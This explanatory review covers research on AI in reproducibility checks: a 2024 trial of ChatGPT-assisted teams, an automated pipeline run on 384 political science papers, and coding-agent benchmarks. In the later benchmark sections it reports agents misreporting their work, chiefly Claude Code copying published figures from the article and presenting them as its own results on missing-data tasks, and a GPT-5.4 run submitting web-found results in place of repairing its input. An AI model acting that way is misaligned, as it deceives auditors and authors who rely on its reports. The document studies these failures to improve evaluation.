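The focus groups are weak evidence of how much each problem mattered. Only eight of the 25 participants had been in AI-led teams, and the discussions took place at least five months after the events. All the participants already knew the trial's main results, which may have shaped what they remembered. Those from AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, although the trial found no such effect. The researchers treat the discussions as a source of possible explanations for the results, not as separate proof. They also made the chats public, so someone could count how many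 teams ran into each problem.

Lack of skill with ChatGPT does not seem to have been the main cause. In the draft's figures, one of the six AI-led teams with an advanced ChatGPT user reproduced the results, compared with 12 of the other 29. These figures show no benefit from experience, though six teams are too few to conclude that it hurts.

### Why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, even though they could use ChatGPT in addition to everything the human-only teams did. After adjustment for team size, seniority, article and whether teams met in person, the gap is about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

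Brodeur and colleagues suggest in the draft that some teams relied on ChatGPT too much and accepted its suggestions without looking further. This is plausible, because someone who asks ChatGPT to look for errors in a cleaning script may read the script less carefully, and GPT-4 often missed errors that do not stop the code from running.

The trial has little direct evidence for this explanation. In the draft, AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found fewer errors, as one would expect if they relied on ChatGPT too much, but in the published article they found more. Neither comparison is statistically significant. Teams also chose how much to use ChatGPT, so those already struggling may have used it more.

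Motivation could also explain part of the gap. Participants knew which group they were in, and many cared about reproducibility. The published article acknowledges that skilled programmers may have tried harder in human-only teams, while members of the other teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. If so, AI reduced the number of errors found by affecting how hard people worked rather than by giving them bad advice.

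A third possibility is that the AI-assisted teams were slightly weaker by chance. Their members averaged 8 years of coding experience, compared with 9.4 in human-only teams. Random assignment could produce a difference this small. The main analysis adjusts for academic rank but not for coding experience.

The gap also differed by software. In the draft, human-only teams working in Stata found about one more major error than AI-assisted teams, but there was no gap in R. ChatGPT may have been less useful for Stata, or, since Stata and R teams worked on different articles, the difference may come from the kinds of errors in those articles.

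The counts themselves depend on how the organisers classified each error, and they changed between the two versions of the study.

| Errors found per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, draft | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Major, published | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor, draft | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minor, published | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For minor errors, human-only teams did best in the draft and AI-assisted teams did best in the published article, so neither group was clearly better at finding them. For major errors, the order is the same in both versions, but this result is less certain than the gap in reproduction rates. The number of major errors found varied widely among human-only teams, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the group's lead. Without the adjustments, the difference is only just significant (p = 0.049). The share of known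 errors missed was only about four percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial therefore gives moderate evidence that ChatGPT made teams worse at finding major errors, and no good evidence that it made them better. It also did not save them time on average. In the draft's figures, the median AI-assisted team reproduced the results in 72 minutes, compared with 78 for the median human-only team, but a few AI-assisted teams took most of the day.

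### What the 37% measures

The 37% success rate came from a 2024 chatbot working through people who could not look at the files. An agent can work with the files directly. In tests by Shah and colleagues, agents repaired many more scripts than repeated prompting did with the same model.

Current agents have made the 2024 result out of date. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, for example, found that two commercial coding agents could reproduce a large share of results from packages known to work. The trial itself showed little progress during 2024. AI-led teams were more than 50 percentage points behind human-only teams at most events, though the gap was slightly smaller at the last one. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that autumn, but they were of little use to AI-led teams because they could not accept files.

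The published article calls the 37% rate a lower bound on what a well-designed autonomous system could do. This is probably right, although two features of the trial may have inflated the rate. Some AI-led teams may have looked at the files despite the rules. They had little to gain, since their co-authorship did not depend on success, but they could have been tempted after seven hours of failed prompts. Researchers also chose the prompts and could fix file paths themselves, so ChatGPT did not work entirely alone.

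More importantly, three of the organisers had reproduced all the selected results before each event, with only small changes such as new file paths. When a team failed to reproduce a result, the cause was therefore the team's work rather than the article, so the 94% for human-only teams is not an estimate of how many published results reproduce.

The trial also could not test whether ChatGPT would wrongly report that a faulty result had reproduced, which a journal would need to know before using such a system for screening. Suppose a journal has 100 articles, of which 85 are reproducible, and an automated system reproduces 37% of those 85. It would clear about 31 articles and leave 69 for people to check, 54 of them reproducible. This would save nearly a third of the work, but only if the system cleared none of the 15 faulty articles.

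The trial remains useful as a comparison between people working with and without AI. Reproducing the selected results took the human-only teams less than an hour and a half on average, so there was little for an assistant to improve. Finding errors was much harder, and ChatGPT did not help teams do it. Better models will find more errors themselves, but they may also make people check less carefully. A new trial could measure the combined effect by giving current agents to only some teams and including articles whose results do not reproduce.

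### The institute's AI Engine

Two of the trial's organisers, Brodeur and Barbarioli, have since written *The Replication Engine*, which proposes an automated system for checking articles submitted to journals. One agent would extract an article's results, and a second would run the code and compare its output with those results. A third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would run robustness checks. Each part of the analysis would get a green badge for full agreement, amber for minor differences, or red for a serious problem. The system's report would go to the editors and the author, and to readers if the journal published the article.

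They ask the US government for $10 million over three years to build the system and check 15,000 articles, or about $670 each. That is within the range of existing estimates for human checks, but it includes development, so later checks should be cheaper.

The trial does not support Brodeur and Barbarioli's claim that AI can find subtle errors that human reviewers miss. AI-led teams in their own trial found only 0.23 major errors each, on average. The third agent in this plan would have to do much better than ChatGPT did in 2024. The system would also need a low rate of false alarms, because a red badge could harm an author's reputation.

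The Institute for Replication has since added an "AI Engine" to its website, listed in the menu of its *Newsletter* page. The name suggests that it grew out of this proposal. There appears to be no published evaluation of it so far, and no repeat of the trial with agents.

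## An automated pipeline applied to 384 political science papers

AI-led teams did badly in the 2024 trial partly because ChatGPT could not work directly with the replication packages. Xu and Yang's pipeline, by contrast, downloads a package, repairs and runs the code, and compares the output with the article's tables. In the March 2026 version of their study, they apply it to 384 quantitative articles published between 2010 and 2025 in the three leading political science journals: the *American Political Science Review* (APSR), the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) and the *Journal of Politics* (JOP).

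### How the pipeline works

The pipeline starts from the article's PDF. One program extracts the title, the authors and any link to a repository, and a second downloads the package. An early version searched repositories by keyword, which sometimes returned the wrong dataset. Checking the PDF for a link before searching by keyword raised the success rate from 63% to 89% on the papers used for development.

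A third program prepares the code. It corrects folder paths, converts old commands to current syntax, and removes commands that draw graphs or wait for user input. It also handles quirks of particular repositories. Harvard Dataverse, for example, stores Stata datasets as plain-text tables, so a script that tries to load the original Stata file may not find it.

The next program runs all the Stata, R and Python scripts and logs every regression, including its coefficients, standard errors and sample size. A language model that can read images then extracts the coefficients from the article's regression tables, and a matching program looks for each one in the log.

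An article is fully reproducible if every coefficient matches, largely reproducible if at least 80% do, and partly reproducible if at least 50% do. Articles below 80% go through up to three rounds of fixes before they get a final verdict.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, directs these programs. When one fails, Claude reads the log and compares the error with a written list of earlier failures and their solutions. If the error is listed, Claude applies the documented solution. If it is new, Claude proposes a diagnosis and a fix, which a person reviews before it becomes part of the next version.

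Claude does none of the statistical work, because a language model might make different choices from one run to the next or adjust the analysis until it matched the published number. Any match therefore has to come from the authors' own code, apart from the repairs.

Language models can still affect the verdict because one of them reads the published numbers. If it misreads a digit, a correct result will usually look like a failure, and people reviewed the failures. If it skips a row, the pipeline checks one coefficient fewer, and probably nobody will notice.

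Some repairs could also change the analysis. When a script calls a file that is not in the package, the pipeline looks for one with a similar name, so a call to "script.do" may run "script_rep.do". This is usually the right file, but a package can contain several drafts of the same script. A rule for removing graphics commands at first also removed a function called "estimate_plot_data" because of its name. Xu and Yang found that many such faults produce no error message, which is one reason the pipeline checks results separately from whether the code runs.

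### One article from start to finish

Xu and Yang illustrate the process with a 2017 AJPS article by Miguel Rueda about vote buying in Colombia. Rueda examines whether vote buying is less common where polling stations are larger. Station size may be related to other causes of vote buying, so he uses an instrumental variable, a variable that affects station size but should affect vote buying only through station size. His instrument is the maximum size election authorities set for a station.

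The pipeline ran all 25 Stata scripts successfully and matched 31 of 35 coefficients (89%). It matched all 27 coefficients in three of the tables, four of the five in another, and none of the three in the last. All four misses depended on one file of survey data that Rueda was not free to share. The article is classed as largely reproducible, but the headline rate includes only full reproductions, so the article counts as a failure there even though nothing suggests that any of its numbers are wrong.

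The run took less than four minutes, most of it spent on additional statistical tests of the instrumental-variable results. These tests show that reproducing a result can reveal little about its strength. One of the matched coefficients, −5.644, is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and leaving out a single municipality changes it to about −2.0.

The automated report on Rueda's article also wrongly describes the instrument as "the published electoral results for small voting groups". A language model probably wrote this description. The mistake did not affect the numbers, because the fixed code only needs the variable's name.

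### Where articles drop out

| Stage | Articles remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 | |
| Replication package found | 275 | 109 |
| Data accessible | 251 | 24 |
| Every coefficient matched | 237 | 14 |

Missing packages and restricted data account for 133 of the 147 articles that the pipeline did not fully reproduce. A person might be able to reproduce some of the 24 articles with inaccessible data, because the pipeline does not fetch data from outside the package, even publicly available survey data.

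Of the last 14 articles, two were largely reproducible, nine partly, and three not at all. The supplement gives a reason for each. In seven cases, the package lacked some data or code, or a data file was unreadable. Most of the other cases reflect limits of the pipeline. For example, some articles report transformed coefficients, which the pipeline could not match to the raw output.

Xu and Yang identified only one article of the 251 whose code ran properly but gave different coefficients from those published. This is surprisingly few, given that the American Economic Association's sample report lists several mismatches in a single package and that 12% of SCORE papers with both data and code failed even the approximate standard. Political scientists who publish in these three journals may be unusually careful, but the pipeline may also miss some mismatches.

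The pipeline repaired authors' errors in ten packages. Four needed Stata add-ons that the authors had not supplied. In another, the script used a column name that did not exist in the data. One package lacked a data file, but the remaining scripts still matched every coefficient in the main text.

According to a footnote, all ten repaired articles count as fully reproducible. The supplement lists one of them as only partly reproducible, and the totals add up only if the supplement is right. The other nine are among the 237 successes, and counting them as failures would lower the rate among articles with accessible data from 94% to 91%. Even 91% is not a push-button reproduction rate, because the pipeline also fixes paths and removes graphics commands in other packages.

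Authors could fix many of these faults before depositing their files. Backlist's *ReproAI* describes a plugin of the same name that turns the in-house pipeline into a tool for authors. Authors with confidential data may prefer Metacheck, which, according to The 20% Statistician, can run on their own computer without sending anything to an outside server.

### Estimating the rate for all 3,464 articles

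The sample contains eight articles per journal per year, but the journals published between 27 and 177 eligible articles a year. To estimate the rate for all 3,464 articles, Xu and Yang give more weight to the years in which a journal published more:

estimated rate = Σ(N × p) / ΣN

Here, N is the number of eligible articles that a journal published in a given year, and p is the share of the eight sampled articles that fully reproduced. Suppose one journal published 177 articles in a year and six of its eight reproduced, while another published 27 and two of its eight reproduced. The simple average is 50%, but the weighted rate is 68% because the first journal published most of the articles.

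The weighted rate for the whole period is 67.2% (95% confidence interval 62.9% to 71.4%), compared with 61.7% in the unweighted sample. It is much higher after the journals adopted transparency rules.

| Journal | Rules apply from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| APSR | 2016 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| AJPS | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| JOP | 2015 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| All three | | 29.6% | 79.8% |

These rates cover all articles, including those without a package. The confidence interval is 22% to 37% before the rules and 75% to 85% after, so chance cannot explain the rise.

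### Did the transparency rules cause the rise?

The rules came out of the Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) initiative. In 2014, the editors of 27 political science journals, including these three, promised in a joint statement that by January 15, 2016 they would require authors to make the data they cited available in a trusted repository at publication.

Such a rule does not require anyone to check the files. AJPS went further in 2015 and contracted the Odum Institute, a social science centre at the University of North Carolina, to run the code before publication. APSR and JOP began checking packages only around 2021.

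The timing suggests that deposit rules made a difference. At AJPS and JOP, many articles from the early 2010s already stated that their data were available, but Xu and Yang often could not download a package, or the package lacked usable data. Packages with usable data became the norm only around 2015 and 2016, when the rules took effect. A gradual change in researchers' habits would probably not produce such a sudden improvement.

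Part of the difference between the two periods may come from packages that are no longer online. In a separate set of 67 articles, discussed below, 12 had lost their packages this way. If early articles in the main sample lost theirs at the same rate, the reproduction rate before the rules would have been about 36% at publication instead of 30%. Even a much higher rate of loss would leave most of the rise unexplained.

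Xu and Yang also conclude that checking packages, not just requiring a deposit, drove the improvement. The evidence for this is much weaker, because JOP did not check packages until about 2021, yet its rate for 2015–2025 is only three percentage points below that of AJPS, which checked them throughout. The two journals' confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

By a rough calculation, JOP's reproduction rate rose from 21% to at least 66% with a deposit rule alone, before the journal started checking. This assumes that JOP published the same number of articles each year. If every article from 2021 to 2025 reproduced, the rate for 2015–2020 would have to be about 66% to give the overall rate of 81.2%. If some of the later articles failed, the 2015–2020 rate would be higher.

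APSR provides better evidence that checking matters. It required deposits from 2016, but the share of its articles that said their data were available rose most steeply after 2019 or 2020, around the time it started to check packages. Its reproduction rate since 2016 is also the lowest of the three. Authors may ignore a deposit rule if nobody looks at the files, as Chang and Li found at some economics journals.

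Checks do not seem to have had much effect on whether deposited code works. Xu and Yang report that few results failed in any period when the data were accessible, which leaves little room for improvement. However, checks might have kept standards high as less careful authors also began to deposit files.

The three journals adopted deposit rules at almost the same time, so comparing them with each other cannot separate the effect of the rules from other changes in the field. Political science journals that did not sign the 2014 statement would make a better comparison group.

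### Speed

When the pipeline finds no package, it usually stops within two minutes. When it finds one, the median time from download to verdict is under ten minutes, though the most complex packages take up to about an hour. At these median times, a single computer could process the whole sample in about two days, and several computers could share the work. Downloading files and running the authors' code take most of the time, and the language model takes very little.

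This is much faster than a person. In the 2024 trial, human-only teams took 82 minutes on average to reproduce a few selected results. The comparison leaves out the work of building the pipeline and reviewing its failures, which Xu and Yang do not measure. This work matters less as the number of articles grows, but a new field with different software and data formats would bring new failures to diagnose.

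### The check against 67 studies

Xu had already worked on a large manual reanalysis. For *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), he, Lal, Lockhart and Zu collected 67 articles from the same three journals and verified the main instrumental-variable estimate in each. The project took about four years. Xu and Yang used these verified estimates to test the pipeline.

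The pipeline processed 55 of the 67 articles (82%) without help. It could not retrieve the packages for the other 12 because they were no longer publicly available. When Xu and Yang supplied copies saved from the earlier project, the pipeline reproduced the estimates in all 67 articles. It also did so for all 25 newer articles they added.

The 100% success rate is good evidence that the pipeline can run a wide variety of packages, but it partly measures how well Xu and Yang fixed known problems. They developed many of the pipeline's repairs by studying failures in these same articles. They first encountered about 40% of the types of problem during the evaluation itself, then added solutions for them. They acknowledge that the pipeline may do less well on other articles.

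The test also provides little evidence about the 94% rate in the main study. It covers at most three estimates per article, which the pipeline finds in the code, and skips the step that reads every number in the tables and searches for matches. Since people had already reproduced all 67 estimates, the test cannot show how often the pipeline would accept a number that does not reproduce.

One of the comparisons in this test is looser than in the main study. After running the original code, the pipeline estimates the same model again in R to check that it found the right data and variables. For one of Rueda's estimates, the original code gives −2.965 and the new estimate is −2.989. The report rates this agreement as excellent, although the numbers differ in the second decimal.

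With the data in a common format, Xu and Yang could run the same statistical tests on 215 estimates from the 92 articles. The median instrumental-variable estimate was three times as large as the estimate from an ordinary regression. In observational studies, the gap was larger when the instrument was more weakly related to the variable of interest, as one would expect if some instruments also affected the outcome in other ways. The researchers found no such pattern in studies whose instrument came from an experiment. Such tests may be more valuable than the reproductions, because they can reveal problems that rerunning the code would only repeat.

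### When a match may be a coincidence

In the main study, a recomputed coefficient must equal the printed one exactly after rounding. The pipeline pairs printed and recomputed coefficients to get the best overall agreement, using each recomputed coefficient only once. Requiring an exact match is strict if the pipeline compares the right pair of numbers, but a package may produce hundreds of coefficients, and one of them may equal the printed number by coincidence.

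Suppose the bus-pass article reports an effect of 3.1 days for all participants and 2.8 for women. The code gives 3.1 and 2.5, so the number for women is wrong. But the package also contains 50 regressions for the appendix, one of which happens to give 2.8 for people over 40. A program that searches the whole log could match the article's 2.8 to this result and report that both of the article's numbers were reproduced.

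Such coincidences could be common. Suppose the log contains 500 coefficients, each equally likely to take any of the 201 two-decimal values from −1.00 to 1.00. The chance that none of them equals a given printed value is (200/201)^500, or about 8%, so a wrong number in the article would match at least one coefficient about 92% of the time.

| Coefficients searched | Two decimals | Three decimals |
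|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 92% | 22% |

Real coefficients tend to cluster near zero, so a small printed value is more likely than a large one to match by chance.

An article whose numbers were all wrong would usually fail. If it printed 20 coefficients, then given the 92% chance above, it would pass as fully reproducible about 18% of the time with two decimals and almost never with three. The greater risk is that an article with one or two wrong numbers passes. Using each recomputed coefficient only once does little to prevent this, because after the correct matches, most of the coefficients in the log are still available to match a wrong number.

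The pipeline may have a better safeguard. In their diagram of the system, Xu and Yang mention "fingerprinting" of tables and commands, which suggests that the program first matches regressions to tables. If this narrowed the search to about ten coefficients, the chance of a false match would fall to 5% with two decimals. But Xu and Yang don't explain in the article or the supplement how the fingerprinting works or how often it picks the right regressions.

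Some evidence suggests that the matching is not too lenient. In one article, the code printed results that seemed to belong to the appendix, and Xu and Yang did not accept them as matches for the main table. In several others, tables that relied on missing data stayed unmatched. Rueda's article is one of these, but it is weak evidence because its coefficients have three decimals. Even if the program had searched 500 candidates, all four missing coefficients would have stayed unmatched more than a third of the time.

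The larger problem is that people reviewed only the failures. They could correct articles that the pipeline had wrongly failed but not those it had wrongly passed, so the remaining mistakes probably make the reproduction rate too high. Checking a random sample of the 237 successes by hand would help. If a check of 50 found no false matches, the share of successes with false matches would probably be below 6%. Another test would compare each article's tables with the output of a different article's package, where any match must be a coincidence.

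The pipeline could also require the standard error to match. It already logs standard errors but does not use them in the verdict. In the example with 500 coefficients and two decimals, requiring both the coefficient and the standard error to match would reduce the chance of a false match from 92% to 12%, if each standard error were equally likely to take any of 20 values.

Comparing standard errors would also detect mistakes that the pipeline currently ignores, like those in the American Economic Association's sample report. Under Xu and Yang's rule, an article with such mistakes could still count as fully reproducible, even though its claims about statistical significance might be wrong.

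The 94% is hard to compare with SCORE, where analysts precisely reproduced 75% of papers with both data and code. SCORE covered a wider range of journals and mostly earlier years, and it also checked sample sizes and p-values, which the 94% does not cover. For coefficients, the 94% reflects a stricter test if chance matches are rare, because every coefficient in the main regression tables had to match.

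## Testing coding agents on packages known to work

When Xu and Yang's pipeline failed to reproduce an article, people had to find out whether the package or the pipeline was at fault. The cause is harder to establish with an agent, because an agent can fail in many more ways and may misreport why it failed.

Suppose an agent reproduces 60 of 100 articles. Perhaps only 60 of the packages work, and the agent handled all of them. Or perhaps 90 work, and the agent failed on a third of those. As long as it never passes a package that doesn't work:

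share reproduced = share of packages that work × agent's success rate on those packages

Running an agent on untested packages gives only the product of two rates: the share of packages that work and the agent's success rate on those packages. To measure the agent's success rate separately, researchers need packages that people have already run successfully, so that any failure must be the agent's. Computer scientists call a set of tasks with known answers a benchmark.

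### The first benchmarks

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a site where authors deposit code with a working software environment. The researchers ran each package three times and wrote questions about the output. In the hardest tasks, the agent got the code, data and README but had to build the environment itself. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed 21% of these tasks.

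In *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents rated the reproducibility of 112 social science papers from 1 (main findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The correct ratings came from published reproduction reports, mostly from the I4R audit. The best existing agent gave the correct rating for 21.4% of papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. An agent that Hu and colleagues adapted for the task reached 36.6%. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 44.6% by dividing the work among several agents, still using GPT-4o.

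Even an accuracy of 44.6% is barely better than a program could achieve without looking at the packages. The correct rating was 4 for 48 of the 112 papers, so a program that always answered 4 would be right 43% of the time.

REPRO-Bench includes faulty packages on purpose, so a failed run could again be due to either the package or the agent. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that their system rated 49 papers irreproducible, but only 17 of them were. In most of the other 32 cases, the system had failed to install the software, had run the scripts in the wrong order, or had not found the right output. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which two agents reported missing data although the files were in another folder of the package.

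Later benchmarks have gone in different directions. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers replication on new data, while SocSci-Repro-Bench returns to packages that work.

### How SocSci-Repro-Bench works

*Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, March 2026) introduced this benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication. The June version, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, has the same main results and adds a test on CORE-Bench.

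The researchers searched for papers on 13 topics, such as misinformation and inequality, mainly in *Nature*, *Science*, their sister journals and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They kept papers with public data and R, Python or Stata code that produced at least two of the main text's figures or tables. They ran each package three times and wrote two to seven tasks per paper, using only results that matched the article every time. For example, they dropped one task because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

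| Type of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 89 | Report a coefficient to three decimals |
| Pattern in a graph | 87 | Name the measure with the highest coefficient |
| Yes or no | 29 | Is this effect significant at the 5% level? |
| Missing data | 10 | The correct answer is "No Data" |
| Feature of a graph | 6 | Report the label of an axis |

The ten missing-data tasks test whether an agent admits that it can't reproduce a result. For instance, the package for one paper on cheating in surveys includes the German sample but not the American one, so a question about the American respondents can't be answered from the package.

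Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and other clues from the packages, along with saved results and preregistrations. They then had Claude Code search for anything they had missed. During the test, the agents could install software but not search the web.

The tasks are easier than an ordinary reproduction in that the instructions specified which scripts the agents should run and which they should skip. Real packages often leave this unclear, and choosing the wrong script was a common cause of failure in PaperRepro.

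Three matching runs also don't guarantee a correct answer key. A result that comes out the same way only 80% of the time will still do so in three straight runs about half the time. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a CORE-Bench task of this kind, whose answer changed on later runs. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench's hardest test set, such as a wrong answer key or a dataset no longer online. In 20 tasks, agents could get the answer from files already in the package without reproducing anything. Removing saved results should make such shortcuts rarer in SocSci-Repro-Bench. However, there appears to be no similar audit of that benchmark, so some of the agents' apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark itself.

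### From tasks to papers

Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. They ran each agent through the whole benchmark three times and averaged the results.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Tasks without an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Tasks with a wrong answer | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |

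A paper counts as reproduced only if the agent gets all of the paper's tasks right, and the average paper has about four. If errors fell on tasks at random, Claude Code would get all four right in 0.934⁴, or 76%, of papers, which is close to the actual 78%. Codex would do so in only 0.621⁴, or 15%, of papers, but its actual rate is more than twice that. Its errors must therefore cluster in certain papers, as they would if being unable to run a package made it fail several tasks at once.

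Claude Code gave about 15 wrong answers per run, spread over about 12 papers. These errors can mislead an auditor because a wrong number looks like a discrepancy between the article and its code, whereas a run that stops is an obvious failure. An auditor who used Claude Code on 100 sound papers with similar tasks would get at least one false discrepancy in about 22 of them.

The packages still had the usual faults in paths and libraries. Claude Code got past all of them, but Codex often did not. Codex failed most often on Stata tasks (39%), partly because Stata was not installed. Claude Code still answered 94% of the Stata tasks correctly, presumably by translating the code into another language.

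Codex also logged missing input files as a cause of failure in two packages. Since Claude Code produced answers for every task, either those files were not necessary or Codex overlooked them. A user without a second agent or a person to check this could easily have blamed the package authors.

### Different prompts for the two agents

The agents received different instructions. Codex got 47.2% of tasks right with the prompt written for Claude Code, so Alizadeh and colleagues gave it a longer prompt that told it to write a new script, fix path and library problems, and convert Stata code to R. This raised its score to 62.1%, and further changes to the prompt might have raised it more.

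The instruction to write a new script may even have hurt Codex's performance. In the logs that Nadgir and colleagues examined, agents that made a targeted repair to the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. The gap was about the same among the 26 packages where agents had tried both, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because agents rewrite code that is hard to repair.

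Those tests also rank the agents differently. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex completed 38 of 39 tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 36. This difference could easily be chance, but Claude Code showed nothing close to its 31-point lead on SocSci-Repro-Bench. That lead is real for those packages and prompts, but it is weak evidence of which agent is better in general.

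### Copying the published number

In another round, Alizadeh and colleagues added the article's PDF to each package. In a further round, they kept the PDF and changed the prompt, as described below.

| | Package only | With the article | With the article and a changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, missing-data tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
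| Codex, missing-data tasks | 100% or 90% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The study gives two different baselines for Codex on the missing-data tasks.

When given the article, both agents did slightly better overall. The share of papers with tasks Codex could not answer fell from 27.0% to 5.6%, probably because the article helped it work out what the files were for. But Claude Code got only 63.3% of the missing-data tasks right, down from 100%. It often copied the published number from the PDF and reported it as its own result instead of answering "No Data".

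If the bus-pass package lacked the state's wage records, for example, the agent could not estimate the effect of the pass, but it could still copy the answer, 3.1, from the article. An audit that compared the two would record a perfect match.

The size of this effect is very uncertain because there are only ten missing-data tasks. Over three runs, Claude Code gave 19 correct answers out of 30, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Counting the tasks as ten observations gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 34% to 85%. The sample is also too small to show that Claude Code copies more than Codex. However, an increase from 0 to 11 errors in 30 answers is hard to dismiss, and the mechanism is plausible.

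Copying may be more common than these ten tasks suggest. In the other 211, the published number is the correct answer because the researchers kept only results that reproduced, so an agent that copied it would get full marks. Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks rose from about 93% to 96% with the article attached, but it is unclear from the scores whether it understood the packages better or read more answers from the PDF.

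An agent with web access can copy a paper's results even when it isn't given the paper. Nadgir and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty because a link pointed to the wrong place. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the link, and submitted one from a different experiment. The run failed because the answer was wrong, but it would have passed if the agent had copied the right number.

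An auditor can make copying harder by withholding the published results until the agent has saved its output, and by having a separate program make the comparison. Hu and colleagues suggest hiding the numbers in the article, which would still let the agent read the methods. Requiring a script that prints each reported number would also help, because someone else could run it.

### When the prompt asks for agreement

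People who commission a check often say what they expect to find. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of this by prompting the agents to try several defensible analyses and report the results closest to the article's.

Codex now gave an answer to nearly every task, and its overall accuracy rose to 74.1%. On the missing-data tasks, it got only 60.0% right and Claude Code 70.0%. Both agents filled the gaps with numbers from the article. The researchers conclude that wording that favours agreement makes agents keep trying after an error but less likely to report that a result can't be reproduced.

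The evidence for the second part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The agents also had the article in this round, so the fair comparison is with the round that added only the article. Claude Code gave 21 correct answers out of 30, up from 19 in that round, so the wording had no visible effect on its copying. Codex's correct answers fell from 27 to 18, which suggests that the wording did affect it, though again on only ten tasks.

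According to the study's abstract, prompts can push agents to search for an analysis that gives the published result. This is a reasonable worry, since an agent could drop some participants or add a control variable until the numbers agreed. But the benchmark can't test this well, because the code in its solvable tasks already gives the published result, so the agent has no discrepancy to remove. The errors on the other ten tasks came from copying. A better test would use packages that run but give a different number from the article, and count how often the agent reports the difference.

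### Did the agents remember the papers?

Most of the 54 papers were published before these models were trained, so the agents might have memorized the results. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways.

The researchers asked the agents to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymized package. Claude Code got all four right for six papers (11%), and Codex did so for none. Codex usually didn't offer a guess for the authors, journal or year but answered 62% of the tasks correctly, so an agent can do fairly well without recognising the papers.

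This is good evidence against widespread recall, but it doesn't rule out recall of some papers. An agent may recognise a study without knowing its exact title. Removing names also doesn't hide what a study is about, since the agents in a separate test correctly inferred 70% to 74% of the research questions from the data and code.

The researchers also compared papers published before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for the older papers and 96.2% for the newer ones. Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%. If remembering papers from training were important, both should have done worse on the newer ones. Only eight of the papers came out after Claude Code's cut-off in April 2025, which makes its comparison weak, but using preprint dates instead gave similar results.

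On the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, both agents got every task right when they could see titles and authors' names. With these removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the agents had used the names to find or infer some of the answers. The perfect scores are also suspicious because Nadgir and colleagues found so many errors in the original tasks that an agent that only ran the code would probably have failed a few of them.

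Another possible explanation is that removing the names damaged some packages, for instance by changing a folder's name in one script but not in another. The share of tasks for which Codex gave no answer rose from zero to 16.7%. That would happen either if the code no longer ran or if it had never run and the agent had previously looked up the answer. Running the anonymized packages by hand would show which explanation is right.

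### Newer models and other scaffolds

The successors to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex seem to have no published scores on SocSci-Repro-Bench. Results on CORE-Bench suggest that these newer models would do well, but also that the scaffold can matter as much as the model.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 completed 27% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks using CORE-Agent, the scaffold Siegel and colleagues built for the benchmark. The same model completed 85% of the corrected tasks using Codex. The Princeton researchers who run the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard declared the benchmark solved after Claude Code greatly improved the score of another model, Opus 4.5.

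Nadgir and colleagues compared models across scaffolds on the 39 corrected tasks, ten of them from social science.

| Scaffold | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |

The models' reasoning settings differed somewhat between scaffolds, and each task is worth 2.6 points, so small gaps in score mean little. But GPT-5.4 scored 46 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex, while Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.1 also scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one. Automated audits therefore need to report the model, the scaffold and the version of each alongside the reproduction rate.

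Nadgir and colleagues asked five OpenAI models how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were correct. Confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it can't be used to decide which results need checking. It was lower when commands had failed during the task, even though such failures did not predict a wrong answer.

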